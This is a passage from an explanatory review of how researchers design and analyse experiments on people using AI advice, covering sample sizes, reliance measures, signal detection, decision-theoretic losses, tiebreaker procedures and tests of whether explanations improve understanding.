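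Amarasinghe and colleagues point out this gap in a 2018 experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthesiologists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The doctors did better with predictions and explanations than with neither, but no arm had predictions alone, so the explanations may have added nothing. The experiments with factory workers and radiologists had no unaided arm, so they measured the effect of the heatmap but could not show whether the AI score had helped.

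A placebo arm, like the random-word heatmap in Lai and Tan's experiment, tests whether an explanation's content matters. Amarasinghe and colleagues showed analysts randomly chosen features in one arm and irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in a purchase's timestamp, in another. Lost revenue was about the same as with the genuine explanations. But all three analysts saw the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by then.

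### Repeated decisions

The analysts took part in every arm, which is called a within-person comparison. In a between-person comparison, each participant sees only one arm. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in skill, so the experiment needs fewer participants, but what people see in one arm can affect how they behave in the next. Varying the order spreads these effects across the arms but can't remove them if, for example, a good explanation teaches people something they still know in later arms.

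Behaviour also changes within an arm. Zhang and colleagues had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation with an AI's advice. Some did all 50 in one session, and others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. Half the conditions included explanations. In the long session, the fitted trend showed the share of people who accepted a wrong prediction rising from about 47% in the first block of five to about 60% in the last, and people spent less time on each biography as the session went on.

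Long series of tasks are common, and Zhang and colleagues list earlier experiments with 20 to 50. If fatigue caused the increase in over-reliance, some of the over-reliance reported in such experiments may come from their length. But the short sessions did not clearly help. Over-reliance fell slightly over time in short sessions without explanations and rose in those with explanations. On average, it was higher in the short sessions than in the long one. Participants also found the many sessions annoying. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the increase came from fatigue or from growing trust in the AI.

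*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which seems to discuss the same experiment, attributes the problem to AI recommending a final decision, which makes it hard for people to stay engaged. This explanation is plausible, but an experiment with about a dozen people in each condition is too small to show whether it is right.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects for any point in a series, such as the doctor's hundredth scan:

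- Global effect: having had assistance on every scan so far, compared with never having had it.
- Immediate effect: getting assistance for the first time on this scan, compared with never having had it.
- Habituation effect: having had assistance on every scan so far, compared with getting it for the first time now.
- Skilling effect: losing assistance now after having had it on every earlier scan, compared with never having had it.

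The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Suppose that on their hundredth scan, doctors who have never had assistance are right 75% of the time, those who get it for the first time 81%, and those who have always had it 78%. The immediate effect is a gain of 6 points and the habituation effect is a loss of 3, so the global effect is a gain of 3. If doctors whose assistance has just been removed are right 72% of the time, the skilling effect is −3 points, which suggests that they have lost some of their own ability.

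A common design shows AI assistance on randomly chosen cases. Wang and Baiocchi prove that this design gives biased estimates if people gradually become too trusting, start ignoring alerts, or learn when to rely on the algorithm. The cases without assistance are then no longer a fair comparison, because a doctor brings to them the habits she formed on the assisted cases.

The proposed alternative gives some people assistance throughout and others none, while other groups start or stop receiving it at staggered times, so researchers can estimate all four effects. If only the global effect matters, assigning each person to have assistance or not can require fewer participants.

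### How many people

Suppose doctors with advice are right 75% of the time, and researchers want to detect an increase to 80% when they add a heatmap. The usual standard is 80% power, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the increase is real, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it is not. For two groups of independent answers, the number needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

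The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.75 and p₂ = 0.80, n is about 1,091. If each doctor reads 20 scans, 55 doctors per arm seem to be enough.

But 20 answers from one doctor are not independent, because a good doctor tends to be right on many of them. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity, from 0 for no similarity to 1 if each person is either always right or always wrong. The required number of answers is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Each arm then needs 3,164 answers, or 159 doctors. Researchers should estimate ρ from a pilot study or earlier data.

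Longer sessions would barely reduce the number of doctors needed. Doubling the session to 40 scans per doctor would reduce it by 25 per arm, to 134, and would risk the changes that Zhang and colleagues observed. No number of scans would bring it below 109 per arm.

Over-reliance is harder to study because it can occur only when the advice is wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, its advice is wrong on 4 of the 20 scans. With the same correlation, detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 45% takes 508 doctors per arm.

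Ignoring the correlation between one person's answers can make weak evidence look strong. Buçinca and colleagues compared 65 people who saw explanations with 19 who saw only advice, and reported a significant difference in accuracy (F = 5.10). Their test has 2,014 degrees of freedom (84 people × 24 answers − 2), so they apparently treated every answer as independent. With a correlation of 0.1, F would fall to about 1.5, which is not significant. Their comparison of the two kinds of explanation does not have this problem, because it treated each person as one observation.

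### Analysing the results

A mixed-effects model accounts for repeated answers directly. For whether person i is right on case j, a simple version is:

log-odds(correct) = β₀ + β₁Eᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ

E is 1 if the person sees explanations and 0 otherwise, so β₁ is the effect of interest. u accounts for some people being better than others, and v accounts for some cases being easier. If each person works both with and without explanations, the model should also let the effect differ between people. Explanations may help on some cases and harm on others, so it is better to draw each person's cases from a large pool than to show everybody the same 20.

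Amarasinghe and colleagues studied three analysts at one company, too few to infer how analysts in general would behave, whatever model is used. They could still draw conclusions for that company, because those three were all the analysts available there.

Researchers can use an equivalence test to support the claim that an explanation has no meaningful effect, since a non-significant difference is not enough to show this. They choose the smallest difference that would matter, say 3 points in either direction, and check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and 3. Suppose the study with 159 doctors per arm finds a difference of 1 point. The interval would run from about −2 to 4, which rules out a 5-point improvement but not a 3-point one. Showing equivalence within 3 points would take a larger study.

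Researchers can preregister these choices by depositing a dated plan before they collect data. Experiments on AI advice often measure accuracy, reliance, trust and time in several arms, which produces many comparisons. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%. The plan should therefore name the main outcome, the sample size, the statistical model and the smallest difference that matters.

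It should also fix the rules for excluding participants, including those suspected of using a language model. Otherwise researchers could see the results and then choose the rule that favours their explanation. Researchers also need to check how a rule fixed in advance affects each arm. If people copy unfamiliar terms from an explanation to look them up, a rule against copying will exclude more participants from the explanation arm, and the remaining groups will no longer be comparable.

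## Measuring reliance and decision quality

Suppose a doctor reads 200 scans and marks each one as cancer or no cancer. She then sees the AI's answer and decides again. On 110 scans, her first answer and the AI's are both right. On 50 only the AI is right, on 20 only she is right, and on the last 20 both are wrong. She keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it. When they disagree, she switches to the AI's answer on 35 of the 50 scans where it is right and on 10 of the 20 where it is wrong.

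She ends with 155 right answers, or 77.5%, compared with 65% alone and 80% for the AI, so the result is augmentation without synergy. To find out what went wrong, we need to know how she used the advice, which some common measures of reliance don't show.

### Agreement and switching

The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's, here 175 of 200, or 87.5%. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer, here 45 of 70, or 64%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found each fraction in eight of them.

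Neither fraction takes account of whether the AI was right. Two other doctors could read the same scans, give the same first answers and switch equally often, with very different results:

| Doctor | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Agreement | Switching | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor above | 35 of 50 | 10 of 20 | 87.5% | 64% | 77.5% |
| A more discerning doctor | 45 of 50 | 0 of 20 | 87.5% | 64% | 87.5% |
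| A less discerning doctor | 25 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 87.5% | 64% | 67.5% |

The agreement fraction also includes 130 scans on which the doctor gave the same answer as the AI before seeing the AI's answer. An AI that judges scans much as doctors do will therefore get high agreement even if doctors ignore it.

Final accuracy differs among these three doctors but doesn't show how each used the advice. A doctor who followed the AI on all 20 scans where it was wrong, and on 45 of the 50 where it was right, would also score 77.5%. She would need a different kind of help than the doctor in the example does, who rejects more correct advice but catches half of the AI's errors.

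### Scoring the first answer, the advice and the final answer

Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of scoring these outcomes, which they call the traditional view (used in ten studies), the appropriateness view (ten) and the dominance view (two). The last column gives the number of scans in the example.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance | Scans |
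|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 35 |
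| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 10 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance | 110 |

In the traditional view, every right final answer counts as appropriate reliance, so the share of appropriate reliance equals accuracy. Over-reliance also includes the 20 scans the doctor would have got wrong without advice.

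Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced the appropriateness view. It covers only cases in which exactly one of the first answer and the advice is right, because in the others we can't tell whether the person judged the advice well or merely shared the AI's opinion. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates the two resulting measures as ratios of counts:

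- Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice = 35/50 = 70%
- Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice = 10/20 = 50%

The dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues, concerns whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. Its labels are easy to misread. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" means changing a wrong first answer to follow correct advice, which is what a person should do according to the other two views.

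Studies define over-reliance differently. By the traditional definition, the doctor over-relied on the AI in 30 of the 40 scans where it was wrong, or 75%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves out cases where the person's first answer was also wrong, which would give 10 of 20, or 50%. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides those 10 by all 70 disagreements, which gives 14%. Readers can't compare such percentages between studies without the counts behind them, so researchers should publish all eight counts.

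When a task has more than two possible answers, a person and an AI can disagree and both be wrong, and neither of the relative measures covers those cases. For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first estimate divided by the distance from that estimate to the advice. Someone who values a house at $200,000, sees an AI estimate of $300,000 and settles on $250,000 has a weight of 0.5. Like the switch fraction, this measures how far the advice moved the person, but not whether they should have moved.

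### Sensitivity and bias

An explanation can improve one of the relative measures and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher with explanations that included examples than with feature-based ones. But relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. People may have become more willing to follow any advice without getting better at judging it.

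Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. Psychologists use it to study how people pick out a signal from noise, and Berger and colleagues apply it to AI advice, with right advice as the signal. They count only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's. For the doctor, the calculation is:

- Hit rate: H = right advice followed / all right advice = 35/50 = 0.70
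- False-alarm rate: F = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice = 10/20 = 0.50
- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.52 − 0 = 0.52
- Bias: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] = −0.26

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so a rate of 50% becomes 0 and a rate of 70% becomes 0.52. In a yes-or-no task, the hit rate equals relative AI reliance, and the false-alarm rate equals 1 minus relative self-reliance.

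The theory assumes that each piece of advice gives the doctor an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right advice is more convincing on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong advice is more convincing than some right advice. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong advice, measured in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that a person with a sensitivity of zero cannot tell signal from noise. With a d′ of 0.52, a doctor comparing one right and one wrong piece of advice would find the right one more convincing about 64% of the time.

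Bias describes how good the advice must seem before she follows it. A negative value means she leans towards following advice, and a positive value means she leans towards rejecting it. Her bias of −0.26 is a mild lean towards following it.

We can use her bias and sensitivity to predict what would happen if the hospital encouraged her to trust the AI more. If her bias moved to −1 and her sensitivity stayed the same, she would follow about 90% of right advice and 77% of wrong advice, and her accuracy would rise from 77.5% to just under 80%. The best possible bias would give her 80.1%, hardly more than she would get by always following the AI's advice. To do clearly better than the AI, she would have to get better at telling right advice from wrong.

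In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one format of advice and 3.8 points with another. But they led people to follow both right and wrong advice more often, by similar amounts. When the AI was wrong, people correctly overruled it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The researchers therefore caution against taking the gain as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

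Sensitivity is hard to estimate for one person. If the doctor read only 20 scans with the same pattern of answers, she would initially disagree with wrong advice just twice, so her false-alarm rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. At 0% or 100%, z is infinite. A common correction avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of times the person followed the advice and 1 to the number of opportunities. Following both pieces of wrong advice then gives a rate of 2.5/3, or 83%, but two cases are still very little evidence. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction when measuring how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones.

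Analysing everybody's decisions in one mixed-effects model is usually better. The outcome is whether the person followed the advice in a disagreement, and the predictor is +½ for right advice and −½ for wrong advice. In a probit model, which uses the normal curve instead of log-odds, the predictor's coefficient is d′ and the intercept is −c. Researchers can then test whether an explanation changes d′, c or both.

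These measures need an answer from each person before they see the advice, but in some experiments people see the advice from the start. Berger and colleagues therefore compare people who saw advice with a separate group who did not. Suppose the AI is right about a scan, and 40% of unaided doctors disagree with it but only 25% of advised doctors do. The advice has apparently led 15 of every 40 doctors who would have disagreed to agree instead, so the hit rate is 37.5%. This assumes that no doctor who would have agreed with the AI unaided disagrees after seeing its answer.

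### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Sensitivity and bias describe the doctor's behaviour but not how much better she could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal reasoner who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, and chooses between the two answers. The rational baseline here is the score from always keeping the first answer or always following the AI, whichever is higher. In the example it is 80%.

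The benchmark depends on what information could help the reasoner choose. Suppose the AI also reports high or low confidence on each scan, and the 70 disagreements divide like this:

| AI's confidence | Disagreements | AI right | Doctor right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45 | 43 | 2 | Follow the AI |
| Low | 25 | 7 | 18 | Keep the first answer |

An ideal reasoner follows the AI only when its confidence is high. This gives 43 + 18 right answers on the disputed scans and 110 on the others, so the benchmark is 171 of 200, or 85.5%. Combining the two sets of answers can therefore raise accuracy by at most 5.5 points above the baseline.

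Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They then introduce a second benchmark, the best score possible at the person's actual reliance level. To compute it, they rank each participant's cases by how much better the AI's answer is expected to be than the participant's own. The ideal reasoner accepts the AI's answer from the top of the list down until it has accepted as many as the participant did. With R for the benchmark, Rᵐ for this restricted benchmark, B for the person's actual score and Δ for the benchmark minus the baseline, the two losses are:

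- Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/Δ
- Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/Δ

The doctor followed the AI in 45 of 70 disagreements. The ideal reasoner follows it equally often, so Rᵐ is also 85.5% and her reliance loss is zero. Her whole shortfall of 8 points comes from choosing the wrong scans on which to follow the AI. Dividing this by Δ gives a discrimination loss of 8/5.5, or 145%. It exceeds 100% because she did worse than the baseline.

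A very cautious doctor might follow the AI on only 20 scans, all ones where the AI has high confidence. She would score about 74%, even lower than the first doctor. All of her 11-point shortfall would be reliance loss, because nobody who followed the AI so rarely could expect to do better. The hospital could help her by persuading her to follow high-confidence advice more often. The first doctor already follows advice as often as an ideal reasoner would, but needs help seeing which advice to follow.

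The first doctor has a reliance loss of zero, but her rate of following the AI is ideal only for somebody who uses the confidence signal perfectly. Until she learns to use it, she would do better to follow the AI every time and score 80%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that trying to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

The result also depends on which signals the evaluator includes. Without the confidence signal, an ideal reasoner would know only that the AI is right in 50 of 70 disagreements, so would always follow the AI. The same doctor would then appear to under-rely on the AI. The best expected score at her reliance level would be 74.6%, below the 77.5% she achieved. If the difference were more than chance, it would again suggest that she had private knowledge.

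Guo and colleagues measure both losses in units of payoff because a large deviation from the ideal reliance level may not lower the payoff. For example, if the AI and the doctor were equally likely to be right in every disagreement, the doctor would score the same however often she followed the AI.

### Reasonable bets that turn out badly

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) write that, to complement an AI, a person needs to follow its recommendations if and only if they are correct. The objection is that this standard penalises sound decisions that turn out badly. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls reliance scored by results "outcome-graded" and contrasts it with "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the person or the AI could be expected to perform better.

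The ideal reasoner in the example follows the advice on 2 of the 20 scans where the advice is wrong and rejects it on 7 of the 50 where it is right. Scoring by results gives this reasoner an over-reliance rate of 10% and an under-reliance rate of 14%, even though no better strategy exists. The doctor's rates are 50% and 30%. She makes 25 errors on the disputed scans, compared with the ideal reasoner's 9, so reasonable decisions that turned out wrong can explain only part of her error rates.

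The objection is much stronger when people have no signal to separate good advice from bad. Without the confidence signal, following the AI in every disagreement is the best strategy, but it produces an over-reliance rate of 100%. A doctor who ignored all advice would have an over-reliance rate of 0% but an accuracy of only 65%. An experiment that measured only over-reliance would therefore rank the worse doctor higher. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis examined, 13 measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance.

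Accepting wrong AI advice is harder to defend as a reasonable bet when the advice is easy to check. Fok and Weld describe a task in which an AI predicts whether a maze can be solved and draws the path. Anyone can trace the path and see whether it crosses a wall, so a person who accepts an impossible path has usually failed to check it.

Strategy-graded scoring requires an estimate of how likely the AI and the person were to be right in each case, and that estimate can be wrong or omit something the person knew. Scoring by results requires only the recorded answers and the correct answers. A practical solution is to report over-reliance and under-reliance by results, alongside the ideal reasoner's rates on the same cases. Readers can then see that the target is 10% over-reliance, not zero.

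### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. The first was Lai and Tan's study of deceptive hotel reviews, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. People did worse than the rational baseline no matter which explanation they saw. The benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, so even an ideal reasoner would have gained little by adding people's judgments to the AI's. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can complement each other.

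Guo and colleagues also compared participants who saw a heatmap with participants who were told the AI's accuracy. Reliance loss was similar in the two groups, but discrimination loss was smaller among those who knew the accuracy. The researchers suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise when the AI was likely to outperform them. It is hard to explain fully how it did so, because the figure was the same for every review and could not by itself identify the wrong predictions. People may have combined it with their own sense of which reviews were difficult.

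In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People with the AI did better than either alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their performance further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than the ideal reasoner would, but this accounted for very little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

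Warning people that the AI makes mistakes might bring them closer to the ideal reliance level, but most of the loss would remain. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend explanations that help people tell which questions the AI is likely to get right and which it is likely to get wrong.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately and others made their own first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues report a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss when people answered first. But in the appendix, where they repeat the analysis after grouping similar cases, they describe a lower reliance loss when people saw the prediction immediately. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether answering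 first improves reliance.

People with the AI's advice estimated the probability of arrest better than people without it, but the two groups' yes-or-no answers were about equally good. A researcher who recorded only yes-or-no answers could have concluded that the advice had no effect.

### Independent judgments instead of advice

If people are poor at judging advice, an organisation could stop asking them to do it. Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

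Across the ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate than AI advice by 4.45 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points across datasets. People who were less accurate on their own gained more. The gain was 8 points for the least accurate third, 3.2 for the middle third and 1.9 for the most accurate third.

| When the AI and the first answer disagree | Person who sees the advice | Independent second person |
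|---|---|---|
| Sides with the AI when it is right | 34% | 71% |
| Sides with the AI when it is wrong | 20% | 53% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Bias c | 0.63 | −0.31 |

The last two rows apply the formulas above to the average rates, so they are approximate. Berger and colleagues attribute the weakness of AI advice to both poor discrimination and too little use of the advice. On these averages, the second person is hardly better than the person who sees the advice at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, but their biases differ greatly. People tend to defend an answer they have already given, and the second person has not given one.

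The doctor in the 200-scan example would therefore gain almost nothing from the procedure, because she already slightly favours the AI. If a second doctor were right on 65% of the 70 disputed scans, the two doctors and the AI would together score 77.75%, compared with 77.5% for the first doctor working alone with the AI's advice. A doctor who followed right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, which are the average rates, would score 71.5% alone, so the procedure would add about 6 points.

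The confirmation tree also accepts more of the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the tree was right about 12 percentage points less often than people with advice. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the tree was right about 10 points more often. A hospital that cares most about catching the AI's mistakes might reasonably prefer advice.

Explanations did not usually remove the difference. Berger and colleagues compared the confirmation tree with 16 conditions in which people received an explanation or extra information. The tree was more accurate in 11, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. Those three were all from Lai and Tan's hotel study, where the second person did little better than chance. Explanations did not consistently increase sensitivity or make people more willing to follow advice.

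The main drawback is that this takes a second person's time. The AI and the first person disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the disputed cases to senior staff, so that experts see only the cases where they are most needed. The choice of second person matters, because people paired with one of the least accurate participants did slightly worse than they would have with AI advice.

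Berger and colleagues simulated the tiebreaker procedure by pairing answers that people had given without AI, so nobody in these datasets worked as a tiebreaker. A senior doctor who receives only disputed scans would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might read the scans more carefully or more cautiously than the participants did. An experiment with real tiebreakers would have to measure any such change, as well as the time they spend on each scan.

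## Measuring understanding and trust

Measures of reliance describe what people do with a model's advice, but not what they know or think about the model. A doctor who rejects a model's advice when it is wrong may know where the model fails, or she may know a lot about scans. Researchers who want to claim that an explanation improved her understanding of the model or her trust in it have to measure each separately.

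### Predicting the model's output

Forward simulation is too easy with many explanation methods if people see the explanation for the very case whose output they must predict. LIME, for example, can display its own estimate of the model's output, so people can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore used different cases for learning and for testing:

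1. Participants study 16 cases with the correct answers and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They study the first 16 cases again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new cases again.

The change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4 is the estimated effect of the explanations.

People can predict many of a model's outputs just by knowing the subject. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who answers every case correctly predicts 90% of its outputs without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal prevented this by using equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong. They also required a prediction for every case, because otherwise an explanation that covers only a few cases would look better than it is.

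In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object to having everyone work first without explanations and then with them, because people may improve simply by doing the task twice. Assigning people to separate groups, with and without explanations, avoids this problem.

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 students, using film reviews and records of people's incomes. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 20. Explanations that showed a similar known case raised accuracy by 9.5 points in a counterfactual test. The evidence for either method is weak, because these were the only two significant results in 20 comparisons, and we would expect about one by chance if no method worked. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not appear to predict how much the explanations helped them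 in the counterfactual test.

### Predicting the effect of a change

A doctor might do well at forward simulation by noticing that a new scan resembles earlier ones with high scores, without knowing that the model responds to a metal clip. Counterfactual simulation can reveal that she doesn't know this. She sees a scan with a score of 0.8, then the same scan with the clip edited out, and predicts the new score. Hase and Bansal supplied the edited cases instead of asking people to think of the changes, because supplying them is easier on a large scale.

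To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers compare two predictions. In the notation of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), x is the original input, y the model's output, x′ the edited input and e the explanation:

- Without the explanation: ŷ′₁ = P(x, y, x′)
- With the explanation: ŷ′₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

P stands for whoever makes the prediction. The effect is the share of correct predictions with e minus the share without it.

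In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) applied this test to the reasons that language models write for their answers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, a "robot's" answer and an altered question, and had to predict the robot's answer to the altered question instead of giving their own. One kind of alteration turned "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" into a question about a sports car. People predicted more accurately when they also saw the robot's reasons.

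The gain depended strongly on how the researchers altered the questions, and also on who took the test. When language models made the predictions, a weaker model gained about 31 percentage points from the explanations and a stronger one about 15, partly because the stronger one already predicted better without them. A gain measured on language models may therefore be a poor estimate of how much people would gain.

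People can score well at predicting a model's output on edited inputs by always repeating its original answer. If 80% of the edits leave the output unchanged, this strategy scores 80%. Hong and Roth found that language models tend to do this too, and measured how often the models' predictions matched the original answer. A simple safeguard is to choose the edits so that half of them change the output.

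People may also be unable to predict what the model will do. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) lets them say so, which distinguishes a misleading explanation from one that is merely uninformative about a new input. It scores explanations on generality (whether people can infer the model's outputs on other inputs) and precision (whether those inferences are right). Researchers need both scores because an explanation that applies to almost nothing can still have perfect precision.

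### Finding errors and naming the rule

In an error-detection test, people see a case with the model's output and judge whether the output is right. This is close to what the doctor has to do at work. Forward simulation doesn't test this, because she may correctly predict that the model will give a score of 0.8 without knowing whether the patient has cancer.

She may also spot errors without understanding the model. If she recognises a harmless cyst, she will reject a high score whatever the heatmap marks. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that sees no explanations. They also need to include correct outputs and count false alarms, since a person who calls every output wrong will find every error. In a stricter test, she has to predict which kinds of scan the model will fail on.

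The most direct test is to ask people what the model bases its outputs on. A doctor who answers "the metal clip" has learned something she can pass on to colleagues. But researchers can mark her answer only if they know the true rule, which they rarely do unless they built the model for the experiment. Answers can also mislead, because some people grasp a pattern but can't put it into words, and others give a vague answer that happens to contain the right term.

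### How much fidelity people need

Developers often judge explanations by their computed fidelity, meaning how closely they match the model, and assume that higher fidelity helps people understand the model better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by asking 200 online participants to predict whether an AI would label a curve A or B.

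Each curve was a random wiggle with an added peak (class A) or valley (class B), which took up 15% of the curve's length and could be anywhere along it. The wiggle had its own peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed a heatmap to find the added one. They still had to work out the class themselves by seeing whether the marked part contained a peak or a valley.

The researchers simulated the AI with a rule they wrote themselves, so they knew exactly which part of the curve a perfect explanation would mark. They shifted the marked region sideways to make heatmaps in which 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the region covered the true feature. Each participant saw only one of these levels. Participants did 20 training trials, learning the AI's answer after each, and then 20 test trials with heatmaps but no feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

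| Fidelity | Participants | Mean test accuracy | Named the right rule | Described only the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 1 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 7 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 9 |

Accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% fidelity than at 100% (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2), and 8.1 points lower than at 85%. Between 70% and 55% it barely changed, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with an interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The researchers interpret this pattern as a threshold between 70% and 100%.

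Accuracy may have stayed flat below 70% simply because people at 70% were already within five percentage points of guessing and had little room to do worse. In an easier task, a 70% heatmap might have helped them more than a 55% one. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so we can't tell whether the poorer heatmaps misled people or were just useless.

The averages don't show the split between participants. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 test answers, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% fidelity, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower fidelity mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the task, so researchers should publish the distribution of scores as well as the mean.

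Of those 23 accurate people, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Wrong answers included the curve's overall trend and how much it varied. Luck can't explain why those nine predicted well, because someone guessing has a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. They may have learned which shape under the heatmap went with which class without being able to describe it, or learned to use the heatmap without forming a correct idea of how the AI worked. Of the 14 people who named the right rule, 12 also predicted well.

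Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor substitute for either test. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% fidelity, 37% still agreed, although their group scored little better than chance. This was one of five ratings participants gave the explanations. All five correlated with accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect (0.28 to 0.43), but at lower fidelity most correlations were near zero. Even with perfect heatmaps, the ratings correlated with accuracy only among people who predicted well (0.21 to 0.33, compared with −0.15 to 0.10 among the rest). This suggests that asking people whether they understand a model is least informative for those who don't, but the two groups had only 23 and 28 people, so the difference between them is uncertain.

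Colin and colleagues had earlier compared six ways of making saliency maps, in experiments with 1,150 people. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted the model's outputs for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times, with different images each time. One comparison group saw no heatmaps, and another saw heatmaps unrelated to the model.

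The benefit depended on the images. When a model told huskies from wolves by the background, people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted 84% of its outputs in the last round, compared with 63% for people without heatmaps. On leaves from two plant families, people using the best method predicted 86%, compared with 79% without heatmaps. On two species of fox that the model often confused, no method helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image the model uses, but not which features of that part matter. Knowing that the model uses the ears doesn't help much if the two species have similar ears.

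They also computed each method's fidelity and found that it poorly predicted how much the method helped people. Some of the least helpful methods had among the highest fidelity scores. Fidelity may still matter, because the six methods' heatmaps also differed in appearance and complexity, and a method with high fidelity may produce a map too speckled to read.

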